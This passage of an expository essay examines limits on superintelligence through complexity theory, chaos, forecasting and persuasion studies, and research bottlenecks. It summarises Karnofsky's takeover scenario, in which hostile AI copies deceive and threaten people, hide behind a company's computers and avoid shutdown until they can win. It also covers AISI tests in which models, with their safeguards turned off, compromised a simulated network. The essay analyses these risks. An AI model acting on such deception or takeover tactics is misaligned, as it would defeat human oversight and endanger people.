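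The refutation also doesn't carry over to every hard problem. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through n places), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Theorists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those results have lost their support, though they may still be true.

### Limits that AI proved

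AI has also confirmed limits that people had only suspected. The most important concerns two calculations on square tables of numbers, called matrices. For a two-by-two matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger matrices are similar but have many more terms. For a 13-by-13 matrix, there are more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

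The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find a 13-by-13 determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. He thought that any method using only addition and multiplication, even if it reuses earlier results, must take a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n for an n-by-n matrix. Theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, where VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

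Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of the conjecture on 23 November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of steps as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best method anyone knows takes about 2ⁿ. The gap between the two is enormous. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the proof guarantees only that you need about 3 million steps, not much more than it takes to read the million entries. The best known method takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

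VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP either, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. For instance, they can read the individual digits of a number and use them to determine the next step.

A day later, OpenAI proved a limit that surprised experts more. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and others kept lowering the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's AI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can lower it further. He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent could get as close to 2 as anyone liked, and he had not expected proving any such limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

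| Question | What experts expected | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does 3-SAT need exponential time? | Many assumed so, with some prominent doubters | No |
| Is the Unique Games problem as hard as NP's hardest? | Divided | Yes |
| Can the matrix multiplication exponent get arbitrarily close to 2? | Many were confident it could | No |
| Does the permanent lack an efficient algebraic method? | Most thought so | Yes |
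| Is P different from NP? | Most think so | Still open |

Experts therefore assumed one limit that did not exist and missed a real one. But these are famous questions, mostly ones that AI managed to answer, so they may not be typical. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

### Hard in the worst case

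Even a proved limit of this kind may not constrain a superintelligence. A problem is usually called hard if every method for solving it takes a very long time on some cases. The cases people care about may be much easier.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a large problem that was solved by methods with no guarantee of being fast. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In May 2004 a team finished proving that no shorter route existed, using about as much computing as one machine could do in 85 years. The best method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n places, which in this case is a number with over 7,500 digits.

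Helsgaun also found a good route without the proof. By June 2003 the team knew that no route could be even 0.01 percent shorter than his. A difference that small would rarely matter to someone planning deliveries or an invasion.

Similarly, in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized algorithm that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries as closely as you like. VP ≠ VNP limits exact calculation, so it doesn't conflict with their result.

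An "efficient" method can be useless too. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, so it counts as efficient in theory, but at n = 30 it needs about 10¹⁴⁸ steps. An exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only about a billion. Lipton (2009), in *polynomial vs exponential time*, recalls the computer scientist Alan Perlis saying that for every polynomial-time method, there was an exponential one he would rather run. Even if someone proved that P = NP, any method that came from the proof might be too slow to use. Programs would still solve most of the problems that people bring to them if someone proved that P ≠ NP.

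### Codes

For a code to be secure, almost all of its keys must be hard to find, because users choose their keys at random. Hardness in the worst case isn't enough, since it could mean that only one key in a million is hard to find. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish only worst-case hardness, so it would not show that any code in use today is secure. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) lists the question of how often hard problems are hard among the basic ones that theorists are still studying.

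Codes therefore depend on more specific assumptions. Many codes designed to resist quantum computers assume that certain points are hard to find in a lattice, the kind of many-dimensional grid that HAWK used. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal Claude model. One gives a quantum method for solving certain lattice problems with extra structure, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That weakens the assumption that these problems are hard for quantum computers. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice codes.

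The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the new method does not break the lattice codes the United States has adopted as standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised people to keep moving to codes that resist quantum computers. In the same week, US agencies and eight technology companies called for a faster move, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Britain's cybersecurity agency attributed that call to separate, unpublished discoveries about codes now in use.

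As with HAWK and AES, the case for an assumption like this is only about as strong as the search for a way around it. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to be less confident in unproved limits in general, though it affected only the guaranteed worst-case running time and did not break any cryptographic scheme.

A proved limit is much stronger, but it holds only under the conditions stated in the proof. In 1949, Claude Shannon published a proof that one method of encryption, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. The sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long, and never uses the key again. For someone who intercepts the encrypted message but doesn't have the key, every possible message of that length remains as likely as it was before, so no amount of intelligence or computing power would help. But the proof doesn't rule out stealing the key or exploiting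 mistakes in how the pad is used. Soviet agencies used one-time pads in the 1940s, but their printers duplicated some pages, so some keys were used more than once, and American codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

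## Limits set by chaos, missing data and slow experiments

Nobody can break a one-time pad by thinking harder, because the intercepted text doesn't contain enough information to recover the message. For many ordinary questions, the available data also leaves the answer partly open. Today's polls aren't enough to predict who will win an election in two years, and a drug's chemical formula is rarely enough to predict whether it will cure anyone.

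### Twelve bounces

Some things are unpredictable even though their rules are simple and nothing is hidden. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used pinball as an example. He simplified the game to a ball that rolls without friction between three round posts. Each post has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between posts are at least 5 centimetres.

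Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d to one side of where you think it is. Because the post is round, the ball hits a part of the surface that is tilted by at least d/R compared with what you expected. It then bounces away at an angle that differs from your prediction by twice as much. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next post, your error has grown to at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each later bounce also multiplies the error by 5. If you start with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next post.

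Heninger says this limit applies to any intelligence, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle would actually allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, but being ten million times more precise would add only ten predictable bounces. A real machine also has a sloping board, worn parts and bumpers that kick the ball, so even a superintelligence with excellent cameras would predict far fewer bounces than these limits allow.

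Chaotic systems magnify small errors. The weather is the classic example, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit on detailed forecasts at about ten days. You can still predict that July will be warmer than January, because averages can be stable even when the details are unpredictable.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They mostly keep it away from the parts of the board where it bounces unpredictably. So although he concluded that chaos limits how well anyone can play, we can infer almost nothing about the highest possible score from a limit of 12 or 22 bounces on predicting the ball's path.

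Another way to deal with an unstable system is to keep correcting it. You can't predict which way a broom balanced on your palm would fall if you stopped moving, but you can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and shifting your hand. A pinball player could likewise open the machine and guide the ball with a magnet.

Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers sent an old spacecraft that was low on fuel to a comet. They made large changes to its path with small bursts of its engines and several close passes by the moon.

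But steering requires information about what is happening and some means of acting on it in time. In AI Impacts' example of a plan that lacks both, an AI locked in a box says something that makes you use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person you meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would soon run into something chaotic. An AI that could telephone people along the way would not need such foresight, because it could see what had gone wrong and try something else.

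Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long periods, when everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They therefore think humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and many things people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data might also just reflect chief executives' need for charm as well as intelligence.

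### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is error that no predictor can remove, because the available data do not settle the outcome. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event really has probability p given the available data, and you forecast q, your average score is

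p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A better forecaster could remove the second part of the error, which comes from misjudging the probability, but not the first. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 60% has an average squared error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and someone who correctly says 70% still averages 0.21.

Irreducible error depends on the data available to the forecaster. You can't predict a coin toss before it happens, but a machine with a high-speed camera could work out the result while the coin is in the air. A superintelligence with the same data as a human forecaster would have the same minimum error. If it could also read millions of private messages, its minimum error in forecasting an election would be lower, though probably still not zero.

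In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) used this dependence on data to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a system can predict better by improving the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its starting assumptions or its data. Calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and their speed depends on the hardware. Starting assumptions are by definition what a system believes before it learns anything, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones. To get better data, it has to interact with the world.

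Benthall's argument shows that a system can't keep improving its predictions forever just by rewriting itself, but it doesn't show how close anyone is to the limit. For 87 years, for example, mathematicians had all the data they needed to refute the Jacobian conjecture but didn't. Benthall also acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive, because the difficulty of getting new data and hardware depends on the system's surroundings.

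### Whether human forecasters are near the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that people are already close to the irreducible error in many important areas. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

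Metaculus has been testing something close to the first prediction since 2024. In each tournament, AI forecasting systems (bots) and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team forecast, does the same for the professionals, and scores the bots' team against the professionals'. A negative score means that the professionals did better. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a score of −20 means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened.

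| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest result. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 94% of the time. But the best individual professionals are still ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

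Other contests suggest that AI has caught up with human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. It also mentions a bot developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably had a lot to do with it.

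In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results on the institute's own test. The superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human scores stayed fixed. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem because both sides answer the same new questions.

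Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting, and by the summer of 2026 it had only matched them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes this prediction and the pair's prediction about persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, which was premature for forecasting.

### What a tie shows

A tie doesn't show that both sides are near the limit of possible performance. In 2002 and 2003 the chess champions Vladimir Kramnik and Garry Kasparov drew matches against the programs Deep Fritz and Deep Junior. Both sides were still far from perfect play, since programs can now beat grandmasters after starting a piece down.

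It isn't certain that the forecasters have tied, either. In the spring tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and Metaculus warned that there were too few questions to establish a tie.

If human forecasters are close to the ceiling, the bots' scores should level off at or just above the human level; otherwise they should keep rising. The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show which is happening. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027, so we may know more soon. Even if the bots level off, the cause might be a weakness in how people build them.

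Daniel Reeves, who thinks people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sports and films. Prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football, and 6% less for box-office takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, replies that sport is a bad example because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close. The markets in Reeves's football data beat a forecast of 50% for everything by about 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer questions about world events, beat it by 0.13.

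Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best humans. He makes three rough guesses about how much better. One assumes that people are as far from perfect forecasting as they are from the best chess play. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, his guesses imply that the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%.

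A few percentage points can be worth a lot to someone who makes thousands of bets, but they don't amount to foreseeing the future. Those figures also apply only to a forecaster who watches events without influencing them, and someone who can bribe a minister doesn't need to forecast how the minister will vote.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives another reason to think the bots can improve, which is that some of them still can't read certain web pages. They can also do a week's research in half an hour. To answer a single question, one bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

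### Persuasion

AI Impacts doubts that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything by simulating the person's brain and testing thousands of sentences on the copy. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, with errors growing noticeably in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy might soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts therefore suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, but it did not check how well people can brainwash each other.

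But an advertiser can persuade people by knowing what tends to work, without predicting anyone's exact thoughts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

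| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them returned and spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

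The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did.

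The results give some support to the idea that people are near a ceiling, but only for the quality of short messages. The AI had no measurable advantage over the best debaters when it had to write as little as they did. But a person can't write 300 words a second, and nobody outside an experiment would make an AI write as little as a person does.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' company had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

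The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The study doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interests, and giving away part of a pound barely is. The participants had also agreed to take part and had little reason to be suspicious. An engineer has more to lose, and more reason to refuse, when an AI asks for a password. But newer AI models are now available, so the results are best seen as a lower bound on how persuasive AI can be.

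### Making the ball rounder

AI researcher François Chollet thinks people can match many of a machine's advantages by using tools. He also argues that intelligence has an optimum. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", which is roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. Such a ratio has a best possible value, so he compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, there is little left to gain. Chollet thinks the smartest humans are close to the optimum but not quite at it.

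The economist Noah Smith had suggested something similar. He pointed out that Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person if you asked him where to have lunch. This may be because nobody could be much better at recommending lunch.

Chollet may be right about the ratio, but other things also determine what a system can achieve. Car engines also have a conversion ratio. A good petrol engine turns more than a third of its fuel's energy into motion, so no engine could be three times as efficient, but you can still build a bigger engine, or a thousand of them. Smith makes the same point about AI. A country can't quickly double its number of clever people, but a company can run twice as many copies of an AI by buying twice as many computers. Those copies can also work much faster than people, as the persuasion experiments showed.

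More copies don't always help, though. In the summer forecasting tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. Many of the extra bots were simply bad forecasters, but even good copies tend to make the same mistakes. If each forecast has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then the average of n forecasts has an error with variance

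s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, even a million copies can't reduce the variance below half of one copy's variance, so the typical error is only about 29% smaller. Copies are much more useful when they do different jobs, such as reading different documents or talking to different people.

### Amodei's list

Even a million fast copies may have to wait for an experiment to finish. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei borrowed an idea from economics to think about this. A farm with plenty of workers but little land gains almost nothing by hiring another worker. Amodei asked what plays the part of land when intelligence is plentiful, and listed five things:

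- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines take time to build and run.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but can't choose between them without results from larger accelerators.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
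- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Slow experiments limit how much time faster thinking can save. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials, an infinitely fast thinker would still need eight years. A thinker that also chose experiments better might need only half of them, which would reduce the total to four years.

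Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, an AI might find a way to test a drug on cells in a dish instead of in live animals, or design an instrument that collects far more data. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would be an enormous change, but much slower than what superintelligences do in films.

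The list describes what would slow down an AI that was trying to help. A hostile one would not ask regulators for permission or wait for volunteers to consent. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and it might have to hide its work.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a precise way to describe how a few slow tasks can hold everything else up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research. Suppose that research consists of many tasks and that AI can do a share α of them. L is the number of human researchers. The last symbol, σ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When σ is close to 0, it hardly can, just as extra flour can't replace missing eggs. However much computing power is available, research capacity can't exceed

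L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the bound is L/0.1², or 100L. Unlimited computing would then do as much for research as 100 times as many human researchers without AI.

The factor of 100 follows from the formula for research capacity. When σ = 0.5, capacity is 1 divided by the average of 1/r, where r is the labour each task gets. Without AI, the researchers spread out evenly and each task gets L in Tadepalli's units, so capacity is L. With unlimited computing, 1/r falls to zero for the nine-tenths of tasks that AI can do. All the researchers move to the remaining tenth, where each task gets 10L. The average of 1/r is then 0.1 × 1/(10L), or 1/(100L), so capacity is 100L.

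The bound depends heavily on both numbers. The last column uses Tadepalli's own estimate of σ.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Bound if σ is close to 0 | Bound if σ = 0.5 | Bound if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2L | 4L | 6L |
| 90% | 10L | 100L | about 370L |
| 99% | 100L | 10,000L | about 130,000L |

These are upper bounds, and getting close to one takes a lot of computing. With α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce gives a capacity of only about 11L, and a thousand times the workforce gives about 93L.

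The formula is sometimes a reason to expect slow progress, but its bound rises without limit as α approaches 1. In Tadepalli's model, AI never learns to do every research task, yet progress can still speed up by itself if the remaining share shrinks fast enough and AI systems use computing power more efficiently over time. Progress sped up this way in 49% of his simulations. He leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, so we can't tell from his model whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration.

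A superintelligence could do nearly all purely intellectual tasks without waiting for a human. The remaining bottlenecks would mostly be physical, such as experiments and factories, or would depend on people's cooperation.

### AI and the economy so far

AI's effects on the economy might show how strong these bottlenecks are in practice. In July 2026, just after an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Smith observed that daily life had hardly changed. AI had begun to do mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier.

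AI had not significantly disrupted employment either, and productivity growth was healthy but unremarkable. Companies were building data centres at a huge rate, but that shows how much they expect from AI rather than what it has done for them so far.

One explanation is that useful technologies spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the time people take to adopt those products and change how they work. He sees a big gap between AI models and useful products. Electricity is a good precedent. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after their owners rearranged them around electric motors. The writer Ruxandra Teslo similarly blames governance and other friction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees that advanced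 AI will spread slowly once it exists.

The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the limit is a shortage of facts. He argues that our knowledge of the world is sparse, and that we use reasoning to fill the gaps between the facts we have. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where the gaps are orderly and answers are easy to check. But most of the world consists of complex systems, and he thinks even a smarter reasoner can't get new facts about them without observing them.

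The bottleneck formula offers a third explanation, if we apply it loosely to the whole economy. Suppose AI could do a fifth of all tasks in unlimited amounts, with σ = 0.5. Output could then rise to at most 1/0.8² times its current level, an increase of about 56%. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of about 4.6% a year.

So far the evidence fits all three explanations. AI has made the most difference in mathematics and software, where people can use it without changing much else, the facts are already available, and few physical tasks get in the way. A field with plenty of data but heavy regulation, such as medical diagnosis, could help distinguish between the explanations. If AI made much better diagnoses than doctors but hospitals hardly used it, that would suggest friction. If it could do no better than good doctors with the same test results, irreducible error would be more likely.

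These explanations have different implications for how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Missing facts or slow experiments would hold back both hostile and helpful systems, but friction mostly slows down people who need others to agree. For example, a hospital may take years to approve a new AI tool, while the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone's approval.

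## Arguing about catastrophe when the method is unknown

Nobody can work out from the limits of physics, mathematics or data how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and most people who warn about one admit that they don't know. They disagree with their critics about how much this weakens the warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story in which an AI wipes out humanity. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story isn't a prediction, because any detailed scenario depends on so many separate choices that it is very unlikely as a whole. For example, if ten steps each have an 80% chance of going as described, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

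*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides predictions about superintelligence into "hard calls" and "easy calls". Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, explains that small changes in the world could completely change the answer to a hard call. Hard calls include when someone will build a superintelligence, what technology they will use, and how it will kill people. According to a passage quoted in *Book Review*, the only easy call is what happens to everyone if superintelligence "gets built anytime soon".

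The same reasoning lets a beginner predict the result of a chess game but not the moves. The more the possible paths to victory overlap, the less their number adds to the chance of victory. Suppose every path required a superintelligence to keep power stations and chip factories running without people, and there was only a 30% chance that it could. Then its overall chance of victory could not exceed 30%, however many paths there were. A critic therefore only needs to refute a step that all the paths share.

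Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that any scenario people can describe understates the danger, since a superintelligence could use that plan or find a better one. That is true if the plan would work, but a scenario can also overstate the danger, for instance by relying on a weapon nobody could build or leaving out an obvious defence.

### What critics want from a scenario

One complaint is that nobody can test a threat with no stated mechanism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but it isn't. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Others complain that people who expect doom rarely predict anything new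 about what will happen before it, so nobody could prove them right or wrong until it was too late to matter.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the arguments for extinction risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but points out that this doesn't make them wrong. Its author is optimistic about AI, and thinks people's estimates of the risk depend largely on their starting assumptions and on how much they trust theory.

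Another reply is that the complaint applies to both sides. If optimists and pessimists expect the same things over the next five years, nothing that happens in those years can favour either side. This is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI will be safe, but it doesn't work against someone who just isn't sure that disaster will happen.

It is not entirely clear how sure Yudkowsky and Soares are of extinction. Lawfare reports that on April Fool's Day in 2022 Yudkowsky posted, ostensibly as a joke, that survival was "unattainable". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare the title to a warning you might give a friend who was about to drink poison.

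You can warn someone about a poison without knowing how it works, because you know it has killed people before. By the 1950s, records of thousands of smokers had given researchers good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, although they did not yet understand how smoke damages cells. There are no such records for superintelligence, so a warning about it has to rely much more on theory.

The lack of a record also makes it hard to compare AI with other risks. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting asteroids and craters, but there is nothing similar to count for AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks even asking for a "probability of doom" is misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he takes the risk seriously but considers the arguments on both sides weak,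 which he blames on the difficulty of the problem rather than on the people working on it. He contrasts these arguments with the evidence for time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), which soon convinced nearly every serious physicist.

Critics have a weaker argument when they say that nobody can prepare for an unspecified threat. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and most of the precautions this money buys work whether a fire starts in a kitchen or a fuse box. General precautions have limits, though, since a sprinkler system doesn't help in a flood.

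Writers also leave out some of the detail deliberately. When Nielsen published a talk he had given in January 2026, he removed a section on specific viruses, although everything in it was already public. He wrote that critics can dismiss a discussion of such risks as too vague if it omits the details and as irresponsible if it includes them. When the details are omitted, readers can't tell whether the writer is withholding a convincing scenario or doesn't have one.

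### Defeat by human-level AI

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky avoids much of this dispute by assuming that AI never becomes much more capable than people. Each system can do what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. In his argument, the danger comes from the number of copies, and it requires no technology that people could not have developed themselves.

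Developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

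They would also have to avoid being switched off. Karnofsky suggests that they might use promises, deception or threats to recruit people who would rent servers and buy property for them. Or they could appear to be working for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. They would mostly behave well until they had enough money, robots and weapons to win. He expects that by then people would be using AI throughout the economy, perhaps including the armed forces, so switching it all off would be very disruptive.

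If this population could defeat humanity, so could a superintelligence, which by definition could do at least as much. Karnofsky therefore doesn't need to know the upper limit of intelligence or guess at undiscovered weapons. Archer, who asks what happens after an AI has gone rogue, can examine the parts of this answer.

Several of those parts are still only assumptions:

- **The AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other.** Karnofsky assumes this "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later essays. He argues that a balance of power between companies or countries won't protect people if all their AIs are on the same side. But if half the AIs sided with people, the hostile ones would lose most of their advantage in numbers.
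- **There are enough of them.** If each copy needed ten times as much computing, the 300 million would become 30 million. On the other hand, the 100-megawatt NVIDIA site described earlier could run about 20 million copies at once on Karnofsky's figure, if they could use its chips at full rated speed, which real programs don't.
- **They can survive long enough.** People own the computers and power stations that the AIs would depend on. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions can also break out quickly when people see a chance to win.
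- **They can turn intellectual work into physical power.** A hundred million engineers could design a weapon quickly, but would still need a factory to build it.

Karnofsky's conclusion holds only if his assumptions do, so his argument does not establish a lower bound in the way that a chess program's win does. He calls his account of how AIs would avoid shutdown speculative. But his assumptions are about familiar things such as computer security and the price of chips, so people can look for evidence about them.

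### What tests of existing models can show

The hostile AIs Karnofsky describes would often need to break into computers. In 2022 he had only a general impression that security holes were common and that competent people could find many of them. There is now much better evidence about whether AI can exploit them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had deliberately left a way in for its earlier tests, but not for this one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest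 cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models' task was to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research, without human help or internet access. Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems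 without having to break in first, though the models had no passwords.

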